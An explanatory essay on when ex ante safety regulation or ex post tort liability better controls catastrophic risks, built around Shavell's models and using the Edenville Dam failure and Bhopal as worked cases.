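# Safety Regulation Before Harm Versus Liability After It When Harms Are Catastrophic

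## Regulation before harm and liability after it

Societies control dangerous activities mainly through ex ante regulation and ex post liability. Ex ante regulation sets rules, such as design standards, licences, tests and audits, that an operator must meet before or during the activity, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Ex post liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, usually enforced through victims' lawsuits. Most hazardous industries are subject to both. Economists of law have asked since the 1970s when one works better than the other. In the best-known answer, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Lawmakers now face the same choice over the companies that build AI systems.

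### One dam, two instruments

Officials and residents tried both regulation and liability against the owner of the Edenville Dam in Michigan. The dam, a 1925 earth embankment about 6,600 feet long, held back a 2,600-acre reservoir called Wixom Lake to run a small power station. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower dams, required the dam to handle the "probable maximum flood", the flood that would follow the worst combination of weather and river conditions reasonably possible in the area. Its spillways, the channels that let water out before it runs over the top, could pass about half of that flood.

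FERC engineers raised the problem of the dam's spillway capacity in January 1999, according to FERC's *Order Revoking License* (2018). A company later named Boyce Hydro took over the licence in 2004, and for 14 years it proposed designs, missed deadlines and received new ones. In 2008 it told the agency that it did not have the money for the work and could not borrow it. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, puts the price of the extra capacity at $8 million. The agency revoked the licence in September 2018, and supervision passed to the state, which required the dam to handle only half of the probable maximum flood. According to one assessment that the Mackinac Center cites, the dam fell short even of that. Revocation also ended the company's right to sell power, which it had described as its only source of money for repairs.

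On 19 May 2020, after days of rain, the embankment gave way. The water broke a second dam downstream, and ten thousand people had to leave their homes. Michigan estimated the economic harm at more than $190 million, according to FERC's *Order Assessing Penalty* (2021).

The lawsuits started three days later with *Clarkson et al v. Boyce Hydro Power LLC et al* (2020), in which residents relied on the federal finding about the spillways. Boyce Hydro filed for bankruptcy on 31 July. In 2023 a federal court ordered Lee Mueller, who controlled the company, to pay the state $119,825,000. Michigan's attorney general called the judgment a deterrent to other owners of critical infrastructure (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Federal Court Orders $119 Million Judgment Against Former Edenville Dam Owner, Operator*, 2023). Mueller then filed for bankruptcy too, according to AP (2026).

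The spillway rule applied whether or not a flood ever came, and the agency's engineers decided how much safety was enough. The threat of a lawsuit leaves that decision with the owner, who compares the cost of a spillway with the damages he expects to pay without one and builds it if the damages are higher. He has to make that comparison years before the flood. A judgment in 2023 can't prevent a dam failure in 2020; at most it changes the damages that owners of other dams expect to pay.

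### What a tort claim requires

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. In an ordinary tort claim, the plaintiff must prove duty (the defendant had to be careful toward people like the plaintiff, as a dam owner must be toward people living below the dam), breach (the defendant took less care than the law requires), causation (the breach caused the loss) and damages (the loss is one that a court can measure in money).

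Causation is hard to establish in the Edenville case. A plaintiff could argue that the spillways were too small, so the lake rose and destroyed the dam, but a defence lawyer would question whether a bigger spillway would have saved it. *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) found that a section of the embankment failed by static liquefaction, a sudden loss of strength in the soil. Landers (2022), summarising the report, traces the weakness to improper construction practices and adds that a full review of the embankment would probably have averted the failure.

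*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) defines the harm that an act causes as the difference between the harm that happened and the harm that would have happened under some other act, so causation depends on which alternative is used. The owner of the Edenville dam plainly caused the flooding if the alternative is no dam at all, but experts can argue for months if the alternative is the same dam with a proper spillway. Where the evidence stays uncertain, courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if the probability that the defendant caused the loss is above 50%, and an owner who expects to stay under that threshold has no reason to fear a suit.

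The residents' case against the state over its decisions about the lake also failed on causation. In April 2026 a Michigan judge cleared the state, finding that rain and a "100-year flood" had triggered the disaster and that lowering the lake beforehand probably would not have prevented it, according to AP. The residents' lawyer has hinted at an appeal.

### Negligence, strict liability and how much of a thing people do

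Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if he took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability he pays for the harm he caused no matter how careful he was. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

The economic comparison needs three symbols. Let x be what the injurer spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and h the harm if the accident happens. Care and accidents together cost society, on average,

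x + p(x)h

and the best level of care, x*, is the one that makes this sum smallest. Under strict liability the injurer pays for his own care and for any harm, so his expected bill is the same sum, and he chooses x*. Under negligence, suppose the court sets the required care at x*. An injurer who spends x* owes nothing further. One who spends less has to cover the harm as well, so his expected bill is at least x* + p(x*)h, which is more than x*. He also chooses x*. J. P. Brown proved this in 1973, and on these assumptions the two rules are equally good at making people careful.

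Under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it also has to determine the required level of care, x*, and what the defendant did. If courts often get this wrong, people may take more care than x* to avoid being found negligent.

The rules come apart once the injurer also chooses how much of the activity to carry on, which economists call the activity level. Take an invented plant where an accident would do $100 million of harm:

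| Spending on care per year | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $3 million | 5% | $5 million | $8 million |
| $6 million | 4% | $4 million | $10 million |

The best level of care costs $3 million and leaves a 5% risk of an explosion. If another year of operation is worth $6 million to the owner before any spending on safety, then under negligence he spends the $3 million, owes nothing if the plant blows up, and keeps operating for a $3 million profit. But the year brings in $6 million and costs society $8 million, which is the $3 million in care plus $5 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, he faces the full $8 million and shuts down.

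Under negligence, an injurer generally expands an activity until the benefit of one more unit equals x*, the cost of due care, when it ought to equal x* + p(x*)h. The difference, p(x*)h, is the expected harm that remains even when everyone takes due care, so it is largest for the most dangerous activities. Courts consider whether a driver was speeding but not whether he needed to make the trip, and Shavell suspects this is because they would struggle to say how many trips are too many. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives research and development as another example of conduct that a court would find hard to include in a standard of care.

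Strict liability can also leave victims with too little reason to avoid harm. If people below a dam know that they will be compensated for all their losses, they have no financial reason to build on higher ground. Courts can refuse payment to careless victims, but that does not limit how many houses are built on the flood plain. Shavell shows that no liability rule based on care alone leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity. This problem is small where victims can do little about the risk, and strict liability looks better there.

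Safety rules, like negligence law, often fail to limit how much of a dangerous activity takes place, since regulators tend to prescribe precautions and leave output alone. A licence is an exception in principle, because the regulator can revoke it. At Edenville the agency revoked the licence, which stopped power generation but left the water behind the dam.

### The goal, and what it leaves out

All of this assumes that the aim is to minimize x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At Edenville, where the spillway would have cost $8 million and the harm was $190 million, the spillway was worth building if it cut the chance of disaster by a little over 4 percentage points over its life.

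ENR's *Federal Regulator Cited Failed Michigan Dam Multiple Times* reports that in 2018 Boyce Hydro put the odds of a probable maximum flood at five to ten in a million over the next five to ten years. At those odds the expected harm is less than $2,000, too little to justify spending $8 million on a spillway. But the company should have considered smaller floods too, because a dam that can pass only half of the maximum flood is in danger from much smaller ones. The judge described the 2020 flood as a 100-year flood, which has about a 1% chance of occurring in any year. If the spillway would have saved the dam, which the finding about the soil makes less than certain, the expected savings would have covered the $8 million in under five years. The dispute is therefore over which probability to use in the formula.

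The sum also doesn't depend on who pays. The Mackinac Center reports that Boyce Hydro tried to get local residents to contribute to the spillway and they refused. If they had agreed, x would still have been $8 million, but most people would think it unfair for residents to share the cost.

Compensation does not count for its own sake in Shavell's analysis. Getting a dollar to a victim through the courts uses up another dollar or more in legal and other costs, he writes, while ordinary accident insurance is far cheaper. He argues that if lawsuits did not make anyone more careful, it would be best to drop them and insure the victims. A family that lost its house in Midland may well feel that Mueller owes them a house, whatever the effect on other dam owners, but the analysis leaves that feeling out. Officials give it some weight. FERC fined Boyce Hydro $15 million in 2021 and agreed to let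 the flood victims collect from the company's remaining assets first. However, the $119.8 million judgment against Mueller was for fisheries and freshwater mussels, and none of it was for homeowners or businesses (Michigan Public 2023).

### Taxes, fines and insurance

A corrective tax is another way, besides damages, to put financial pressure on an injurer. The injurer pays the state an amount equal to the expected harm, whether or not an accident happens. In Shavell's example, the tax on a release of pollution with a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm would be $10,000. A firm with $100,000 can pay that, though it could cover only a tenth of the harm. But the state has to know the probability in advance, while a court that applies strict liability can wait and see what the harm turns out to be. At Edenville the yearly tax would have been $1.9 million based on the 100-year flood and about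 $190 based on the owner's estimate of the odds.

A fine is a payment to the state for breaking a rule. The agency imposed the $15 million fine, at up to $23,331 a day per violation, because Boyce Hydro ignored orders after the flood to start an investigation and inspect its other dams. Fines can also supplement damages that are too low. Courts tend to base damages for a child's death on lost earnings, which are valued low because they are many years away. Shavell proposes that the family recover its financial loss and that the injurer also pay a fine, so that the injurer pays for the full harm.

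Liability insurance pays damages for the injurer in return for a premium. If the insurer can see how careful the customer is, it can charge p(x)h. The customer then pays x plus the premium, so he again has an incentive to choose x*. If the insurer can't see this, the premium stays the same however he behaves, and a fully covered customer gains nothing by being careful. Insurers limit this problem, called moral hazard, by covering only part of the loss. Fear of moral hazard delayed the sale of liability insurance for decades in many countries, and the Soviet Union banned such insurance.

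In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed 3,330 people by the count at the time. In 1989 the company settled with about 500,000 claimants for $470 million, an average of $940 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$470-Million Settlement for Bhopal OKd* (1989). A critic of the deal, writing in the Los Angeles Times' *Union Carbide's Bhopal Settlement Is a Disaster in Itself*, estimated that insurance would cover about $200 million and a company reserve another $250 million, leaving $20 million to come out of a year's profit of $720 million. The $20 million understates the cost to Carbide, since the reserve was also its own money, but on these figures insurers still covered over 40% of the settlement. The critic also writes that the plant had shut down safety systems to save money shortly before the leak. That would be consistent with moral hazard,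 though he offers no evidence that insurance influenced the decision.

### When harm is catastrophic

Harm counts as catastrophic here if it has at least one of three features. It may be larger than anything the injurer owns. Boyce Hydro, for example, could not find $8 million for a spillway, let alone $190 million for the flood. It may be irreversible, like the deaths at Bhopal but unlike the loss of Wixom Lake, which is slowly coming back. Or it may spread over so many people that nobody sues. A victim goes to court only if his own loss is bigger than the cost of suing, so $500 million of damage spread over ten million people at $50 each may never produce an individual claim. Class actions help, but Shavell doubts that they are worth their cost when pollution harms millions of people continuously. People who breathe in a colourless, odourless carcinogen may also not know that anyone has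 harmed them.

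## Shavell's model of when each works better

Liability has two weaknesses in Shavell's theory: some injurers could not pay for the harm they cause, and some victims would never sue. Shavell's 1984 article adds two more factors, which are how much injurers and regulators each know about the risk and what each system costs to run. Shavell does not treat irreversibility as a separate factor. He measures every loss in money, so a death differs from property damage only in the size of the harm, h.

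### Which way each determinant points

Differences in knowledge can favour either liability or regulation. Liability leaves decisions about care to the person who runs the activity, which works well if that person understands the danger best. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of a man who cuts down a tree in his backyard and hits the neighbour's garage. No regulator will know as much about that tree as he does. For other risks the regulator knows just as much, since anyone can see the danger of speeding past a school, and the right way to pasteurise milk is easy to find out. Some health and environmental risks take doctors, epidemiologists or ecologists to assess, which may give a government agency an advantage, though Shavell does not claim that regulators know more in every field they regulate.

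Regulation has an advantage over liability when a firm can't pay for all the harm it might cause. A firm that owns $1 million loses at most $1 million in court, whether its explosion does $2 million of damage or $200 million. Shavell's examples include hotel fires and dam collapses. He adds that liability insurance reduces the problem, because the insurer can pay when the injurer can't.

Regulation also has an advantage when victims are unlikely to sue. A man with lung cancer may not know whether his workplace, medical X-rays or something else caused it, and the disease may appear long after the exposure.

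Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors also have to check factories that will never hurt anyone. If proper care removed a danger entirely, a liability system would cost nothing to run, because nobody would need to sue.

### Why courts can be cheaper than inspectors

The 1984 article mentions the point about running costs only briefly. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, develops it with an example about sprinklers in restaurants. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the long-term risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. That reduces expected harm by $3,000, so a rule requiring sprinklers is worthwhile if enforcing it costs less than $1,000 per restaurant.

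Suppose it costs $500 to check whether a restaurant has sprinklers. A regulator who inspects every restaurant spends that much on each one. A court checks only after a fire, and restaurants with sprinklers have a 1% chance of fire, so the average cost is $5 per restaurant. The threat of a lawsuit is still enough to make owners buy sprinklers, because an owner without them has a 4% chance of paying $100,000, an expected cost of $4,000.

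The regulator can save money by inspecting at random. If the fine is also $100,000, a 2% chance of inspection is just enough to make the $2,000 system worth buying, and enforcement costs drop to $10 per restaurant. The court is still cheaper. An owner who skips the sprinklers raises his chance of ending up in court from 1% to 4%, whereas his chance of a random inspection is 2% whatever he does. Under negligence, the threat of that 4% chance is enough to make owners install sprinklers, and because they do, only 1% end up in court.

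Courts hear few cases, so they can examine each one closely. Shavell thinks this helps explain why a trial over a restaurant fire covers more than the fire code does, and he concludes that obeying the code should not protect the owner from a negligence suit.

This example assumes that the restaurants can pay $100,000, the courts make no mistakes, and a check costs the same before a fire as after it. Shavell accepts that regulation may do better if owners' assets fall far enough below the harm. Running costs also matter less as the harm grows. An engineer's visit costs a few thousand dollars, which is little compared with a $190 million flood, and skipping it means finding out about the spillway only after the dam has failed.

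### Care under liability

The 1984 article on the four determinants is non-technical. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) gives the mathematics.

The comparison of negligence and strict liability above used one injurer and one level of harm. Shavell's model has many parties, which differ in the harm h that an accident would cause. Each party knows its own h. The regulator knows only how h is distributed across the parties, so it can calculate the average but can't tell what h is for any particular party.

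For each party, the best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, as before. Spending another dollar on care is worthwhile as long as it cuts the expected harm by more than a dollar, so care should stop where

1 = −p′(x)h

Here p′(x) is the rate at which the chance of an accident changes with spending on care. It is negative and moves toward zero as spending rises, because parties take the cheapest and most effective precautions first. The x that solves this equation is the first-best level of care, x*(h), which is higher for parties that could do more harm.

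Under liability, a party that causes an accident pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability q, and it can't pay more than its assets, y. It therefore chooses x to minimize

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. This is the same problem as before with q·min(h, y) in place of h. The party therefore chooses x*(q·min(h, y)), the care that would be ideal if the harm were only that large. If q is 50%, a party with enough assets treats a $10 million accident as a $5 million one. Once h is greater than y, further increases in h have no effect on behaviour at all.

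Suppose a dam owner has $10 million, could cause a $190 million flood and is certain to be sued if he does. Because he can lose no more than $10 million, an $8 million spillway is worth building for him only if it cuts the chance of a flood by at least 80 percentage points. It is worth building for society if it cuts the chance by a little over 4 points.

Shavell assumes strict liability throughout and says in a footnote that negligence would give essentially the same results. The worked example below gives some reason to doubt that claim.

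### One standard for everyone

The regulator sets a standard s, and every party has to spend at least s on care before it can operate. Because the regulator can't tell the parties apart, s has to be the same for all of them. The regulator minimizes

s + p(s)E(h)

where E(h) is the average harm. The best standard is x*(E(h)), the care that would be ideal for a party posing the average risk. Parties that are less dangerous than average spend too much, and those that are more dangerous than average spend too little.

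Under regulation, the parties' wealth and the chance of a lawsuit make no difference, because Shavell assumes that nobody operates without meeting the standard. He suggests that patchy enforcement would not essentially change the analysis. Edenville makes that doubtful, because Boyce Hydro never met the flood standard and blamed a lack of money. A firm too poor to fear a lawsuit may also be too poor to comply with a regulation. The regulator can then only stop it from operating, which at Edenville left the lake in place.

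So liability leads dangerous parties to take more care than safe ones, until the harm they could cause exceeds their assets, but nearly everyone takes too little. A uniform standard sets the right level of care for the average party but ignores differences among parties. Shavell proves that regulation does better if q or y is low enough, or if the parties are similar enough for one standard to suit nearly all of them, and that liability does better otherwise.

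The proof for q starts at zero, where nobody takes any care under liability. A regulatory standard of zero would give the same result, and the regulator chose a better standard, so regulation is better at this point. As q rises, people take more care under liability and its social cost falls, while the social cost of regulation stays the same. Either liability becomes better above some value of q, or regulation remains better throughout. The same argument works for y.

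### Why the standard is lower when both apply

When regulation and liability are used together, each party must meet the regulatory standard and is also liable for harm it causes. It therefore takes whichever level of care is higher, the standard or the level it would choose under liability alone.

If a regulator relying on the standard alone lowers it, every party cuts its care, including the most dangerous ones. Under joint use, the most dangerous parties may already be spending more than the standard because they are afraid of being sued, and lowering it does not affect them. Only the less dangerous parties respond, and they were spending too much to begin with. The regulator should therefore set the standard for the parties it actually constrains:

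1 = −p′(s) × (average h among parties that would otherwise spend less than s)

Those are the parties with the lowest h, so their average is below E(h) and the standard is below x*(E(h)).

The standard should still be above the ideal level for the safest party. Raising it slightly above that level costs the safest party almost nothing, and it makes slightly more dangerous parties spend more on care, which they would otherwise take too little of because their incentive is diluted.

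These results depend on liability giving parties some incentive to take care. If every party is certain to be sued and can pay in full, liability alone produces ideal care and the regulatory standard can be zero. If the incentive from liability is only slightly weakened, using both liability and regulation is better than using either alone. If q or y is very low, fear of a lawsuit doesn't lead anyone to spend more on care than the standard requires, so the standard has to go back up to x*(E(h)) and liability adds nothing. Liability does no damage in that case only because Shavell leaves the cost of lawsuits out of the model.

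### A worked example

In Shavell's numerical example the chance of an accident is p(x) = e^(−0.1x). With no spending on care an accident is certain, and each extra $10 cuts the chance to about 37% of what it was. The harm is equally likely to be any whole number of thousands of dollars from $10,000 to $100,000. Solving the equation for ideal care gives

x*(h) = 10·ln(h/10)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A party that could do $10,000 of harm should spend $69.08, and one that could do $100,000 should spend $92.10. The average harm is $55,000, so the best uniform standard is $86.12.

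Shavell reports the best standards for three combinations of assets and chance of suit. The costs in the table follow from his formula and are the average, per party, of spending on care plus expected harm. The lowest possible average cost is $94.62, when every party takes ideal care.

| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Joint use | Standard under joint use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
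| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73 | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04 | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12 | $86.12 |

With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, liability works almost perfectly. A party whose assets cover the harm spends only $1.05 less on care than it should. When regulation and liability are used together, the standard constrains only parties who could do less than about $13,000 of harm, namely those at $10,000, $11,000 and $12,000. The standard is $70, the ideal care for their average harm of $11,000. It improves the result by about a tenth of a cent per party, so a regulator who had to pay anything for inspections would do better to drop it.

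When parties have $70,000 in assets and face a 65% chance of suit, the standard constrains those that could do up to about $30,000 of harm. The average harm they could do is $20,000, for which the ideal spending on care is $76. Shavell reports that liability alone also does better than regulation alone in this case, but by his formula regulation is ahead by five cents, nearly a tie. Using both does better than either alone.

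With $60,000 and 50%, no party would spend more than $80.06 out of fear of a lawsuit. The standard stays at $86.12 and every party spends exactly that, so the threat of liability has no effect.

The differences in cost are small because a few dollars of care reduce expected harm so much in this example. The most dangerous parties matter more for catastrophes. In the third case, a party that could do $100,000 of harm spends $86.12 when it should spend $92.10, and its expected harm is about $18 instead of $10. The standard is too low for this party because the regulator set it for the average, and liability does not make up the difference because the party can't pay. Fixing this requires knowing which parties are the most dangerous, and regulators sometimes do. FERC's flood standard depended on weather and river conditions in the area of each dam, so the agency did not have to treat Edenville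 as an average dam.

The example also shows how much the choice between strict liability and negligence can matter. Take a party with $70,000 in assets, a 65% chance of being sued and potential harm of $100,000. Due care costs it $92.10, and under negligence it then owes nothing. If it takes less than due care, the least it can expect to spend is $94.23, made up of $84.23 on care and $10 in expected damages, so it takes due care. The same is true of every party in the first two rows of the table, so a negligence rule would produce ideal care there without a regulatory standard. In the third row, it would fail only for parties that could do more than about $81,000 of harm. But the court would have to work out the right level of care for each defendant, which requires much of the same information about risks and precautions that Shavell assumes the regulator lacks.

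Shavell also uses the example to compare the costs of running the two systems. He puts the average chance of an accident under liability at about 0.0003 and the legal cost per accident at $200, assuming that parties settle nine out of ten disputes. Multiplying these gives 6 cents per party, although he gives 18 cents in a footnote. Inspections would have to cost less than that to be cheaper than lawsuits. He considers that unlikely but grants that random inspections could save a lot.

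### When only the regulator knows part of the risk

The model so far assumes that each party knows exactly how much harm it could do. In an extension, Shavell splits the harm into two parts. One depends on the party's own circumstances, and only the party knows it. The other is the same for everyone, and only the regulator knows it. For example, a factory owner knows how many people live next to his plant, and the regulator's scientists know how toxic the chemical is. Shavell assumes that the regulator doesn't tell the owners what it knows, because the information may be too complex or technical to pass on.

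Parties then have to guess the common part of the danger. If they guess too low, they take too little care, on top of the shortfall caused by limited assets and the chance of escaping a lawsuit. If they guess too high, the mistake offsets some of that shortfall. The regulator can't see individual circumstances but can raise the standard for everyone if the common danger turns out to be worse than people think.

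In the numerical version, the private part is between $0 and $90,000, and the common part is $0, $10,000 or $20,000, each equally likely. The parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued. If the regulator uses only a standard, the best standard is $84.12, $86.12 or $87.80, depending on the common part. In all three cases, the standard does worse than liability alone.

The best standard changes much more when regulation and liability are used together. If the common part is $10,000, which is what the parties expect on average, the standard is $70, as in the original example. If it is $20,000, the standard rises to $81, because parties with a low private risk badly underestimate the harm they could do. If it is zero, the standard should also be zero, because the parties overestimate the harm and already spend more than enough.

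A regulator's private knowledge is most useful when it shows that the danger is greater than the parties expect. If the common danger is far above what they expect, the best standard when regulation and liability are used together rises to the best standard for regulation alone, and liability no longer matters. This result depends on the regulator being right about the danger, as it always is in this model.

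### Damages compared with a pollution tax

Economists had compared rules with financial incentives before Shavell did. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), Martin Weitzman compared a limit on pollution with a tax on it. As Shavell describes it, Weitzman found that neither has a natural advantage. The government may set either one wrongly, the limit because it doesn't know the costs and benefits of reducing pollution, and the tax because it doesn't know in advance how much damage the pollution will do.

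Shavell argues that liability avoids the second problem because a court sets damages after the harm has happened. In his model, liability falls short because some injurers can't pay or don't get sued, not because the government doesn't know the risk.

That advantage is real, but Shavell overstates it by assuming that courts measure the harm with no uncertainty. In practice the parties argue over what caused the loss and what it was worth, as the residents below the dam found. Only the court has this advantage, too. The injurer still has to estimate the risk in advance, and if Boyce Hydro believed its own very low estimate of the flood risk, the prospect of accurate damages would not have persuaded it to build anything.

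### Does the law follow the theory?

Shavell thinks existing law roughly matches his model. Societies rely mainly on liability for ordinary accidents, such as a tree falling or a man knocking someone over as he runs for a bus. In these cases the people involved know the risk better than any official, the harm is usually small enough for the injurer to pay for, and it is clear who caused it. Regulation is heavier in areas like nuclear power, drugs and carcinogens, where the harm may be enormous, victims may not be able to trace it, and assessing the risk takes experts.

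Shavell also sees the theory of joint use reflected in existing law. Many if not most risky activities face both regulation and liability, and meeting the regulatory standard does not usually protect a firm from being sued. People tend to regard regulatory requirements as a minimum. When liability still has some force, the model likewise recommends a fairly low standard for everyone, with the threat of lawsuits leading the more dangerous parties to take more care than the standard requires.

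Shavell suggests this tentatively and says the match is very approximate. Interest groups influence what gets regulated, and lawmakers often don't weigh costs and benefits deliberately. He is therefore not surprised that some people call regulation onerous and others call it lax.

Shavell's evidence is a set of familiar examples, which is a weak test. Almost any regulated industry could do more harm than it could pay for, so it is hard to think of a regulation that would count against the theory. He also does not check whether the standards are set at the right level. A state can have both regulation and liability, as Michigan did, and still set the standard too low. After FERC revoked the Edenville licence, the dam came under a state rule that required half as much flood capacity, though the owner was no better able to pay for a disaster. The threat of a lawsuit had not become stronger,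 so the model would not justify the lower standard unless the state had reason to think the flood risk was smaller.

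## Injurers who cannot pay or will not be sued

An injurer is judgment-proof if he owns less than the harm he could cause. Boyce Hydro, for example, could not find $8 million for a spillway. A $20 million judgment would have bankrupted it, so a $190 million judgment was no greater threat. J. S. Summers modelled the problem in 1983, and Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) added liability insurance and the decision whether to take up the dangerous activity to the analysis.

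### Too little care and too much of the activity

In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

The invented plant used earlier to compare negligence with strict liability shows both mistakes. An accident there would do $100 million of harm, spending $3 million a year on safety cuts the annual chance of one from 10% to 5%, and a year of operation is worth $6 million to the owner. Suppose the owner is strictly liable but has only $20 million. If he spends nothing on safety, he expects to pay 10% of $20 million, or $2 million a year, in damages. If he spends the $3 million, he still expects to pay $1 million in damages, for a total of $4 million. He therefore spends nothing on safety and runs the plant for an expected profit of $4 million a year, although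 the expected harm is $10 million a year. An owner with $100 million would shut the plant down, because safety spending and expected damages would cost him at least $8 million a year.

Negligence does better than strict liability here. An owner who spends the $3 million owes nothing after an accident, so the spending saves him his whole expected loss and is worthwhile once he owns $30 million. Under strict liability it saves him only half of that loss, so he would need $60 million. Shavell proves more generally that negligence starts to produce proper care at a level of assets that is below the harm and at which strict liability still produces too little. But under negligence a careful owner can still run a plant that ought to shut.

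The advantage of negligence depends on how courts treat causation. A careless owner may escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if he had been careful. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, find that this defence can remove the entire advantage. At the plant, half the accidents would happen despite the safety spending. If the owner pays only for the other half, carelessness costs him 5% of his assets a year, and the minimum assets that make care worthwhile for him are again $60 million.

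The same correction changes the result of Shavell's numerical example, in which a party has $70,000 in assets, a 65% chance of facing a suit and $100,000 of potential harm. Avoiding negligence costs the party $92.10, while being negligent costs it at least $94.23 on average, so it takes enough care. But if it doesn't have to pay for accidents that would have happened anyway, being negligent costs it only $89.68 on average, so it chooses to be negligent.

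### The same example with a $10 million harm

The harms in Shavell's example stop at $100,000. The calculation below extends it to a much larger harm, and the results are not his. With p(x) = e^(−0.1x), ideal care brings the chance of an accident down to 10/h. A party that can lose only y, and faces a suit with probability q, stops spending on care when the chance reaches 10/(q·y). Dividing the second by the first shows how much likelier an accident is than it should be:

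h / (q·y)

For a harm of $10 million, assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the ratio is about 139.

| | Ideal care | Care under liability |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on care | $138.16 | $88.82 |
| Chance of an accident | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| Expected harm | $10 | $1,389 |
| Total cost | $148 | $1,478 |

The party spends only 36% less on care than it should. Another $49 would reduce the expected harm to other people by about $1,379, but would save the party itself less than $10.

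The ratio of 139 depends on the shape of p(x), which in this example falls very fast as spending rises. If the chance of an accident were 1/(1+x), each extra dollar would achieve less, and the ratio would be the square root of h/(q·y), or about 12. In both cases, the ratio keeps growing as the harm grows.

Assets and the chance of suit matter equally in this formula. A firm that has the full $10 million but is sued only one time in a hundred has accidents 100 times as often as it should. But the remedy depends on which of the two is the cause. In the original case, making a lawsuit certain only reduces the ratio from 139 to 125, because the party still has $80,000.

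### A cap on payment and a reduced chance of suit

A lower chance of suit reduces the injurer's expected payment by the same proportion for every accident. A cap on payment, whether set by the injurer's limited wealth or by statute, leaves small harms fully compensated but limits payment for larger ones. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite a Florida case in which a statutory cap limited 65 homeowners to a total of $100,000 from a government defendant, or about $1,500 each.

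Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, point out that when some victims don't sue, dividing damages by the probability of suit restores the right incentive. If one victim in four sues, the court should award four times the harm. This works only if the injurer has assets of four times the harm, and it has no effect on a firm that can't pay for the harm even once.

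Limited assets and a low chance of being sued also have different effects on precautions that reduce the damage from an accident but not its likelihood, such as lifeboats. Suppose a dam has a 2% chance of failing over its life, and a $1 million system of warnings and flood barriers would cut the harm from $190 million to $50 million. The system would reduce expected harm by $2.8 million. An owner with only $60 million expects to lose $1.2 million without the system. With it, he could pay for all the harm, but he would expect to spend $2 million, including the cost of the system, so he doesn't buy it. An owner who could pay for all the harm either way, but had a 50% chance of being sued, would buy it because his expected cost would fall from $1.9 million to $1.5 million.

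With a cap, the injurer takes either full precautions of this kind or none. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that he takes them only if his assets at least equal the harm that would remain, plus an amount found by dividing the cost of the precaution by the chance of an accident. For this dam, that threshold is $100 million. So a firm may neglect emergency planning even though it could pay for the harm that would remain with a good plan.

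### Can poor injurers be too careful?

Shavell assumes that care takes effort rather than money, so it doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that a railway pays for crossing gates out of the same money its victims would collect. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives a simple version of his argument. If a firm that would go bankrupt in an accident spends a dollar on care, it loses that dollar only if no accident happens, because otherwise the victims would have taken it. The expected cost to the firm of a dollar of care is therefore only 1 − p(x), the probability of no accident, so it may spend more than the socially optimal amount, x*.

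The discount is small when accidents are rare. Miceli and Segerson's formula implies that a firm overspends only if the money it has left after paying for care is more than a fraction 1 − p(x*) of the harm, where p(x*) is the chance of an accident. That fraction is 95% if the chance is 5%, and almost 100% if it is one in a million. A firm that could do many times more harm than it could pay for therefore does not overspend when accidents are rare.

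In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) find that injurers who cannot pay in full can take excessive care only through precautions that make accidents less likely. They also find a second reason for this excess, which holds even when care costs no money. A shipowner who decides not to buy lifeboats loses everything if the ship sinks, so he may spend more than he should on navigation equipment. Passengers are then less likely to be in a wreck but much worse off if they are.

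van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, reject Beard's conclusion for firms financed by shareholders. Beard's firm pays for care out of profits it has kept, which it would lose in an accident. A firm run for its shareholders would pay those profits out as dividends right away. Each dollar it spends on care then costs the shareholders a full dollar, and care is too low again.

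Having few assets can reduce a firm's chance of being sued as well as the amount it pays if it is. Miceli and Segerson show that a small firm can also avoid a lawsuit by spending money on care, because that leaves less for a victim to collect. Suppose a case would cost each side $50,000 in legal fees. Nobody will sue a firm with $100,000 or less, since the fees would leave nothing for the victim, so such a firm takes no care. A firm with $120,000 can become equally safe from a suit by spending $20,000 on care.

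### Firms that stay poor on purpose

The models so far treat assets as fixed, but owners can decide how much money to leave in a firm. Van ’t Veld and colleagues describe how oil shippers reacted to a 1990 US law that effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. Some refiners stopped taking ownership of oil until it reached their plants. A Texas trader, Kyle McAlister, offered to own it during the voyage for at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies with one ship each, so that a spill would put only one ship at risk.

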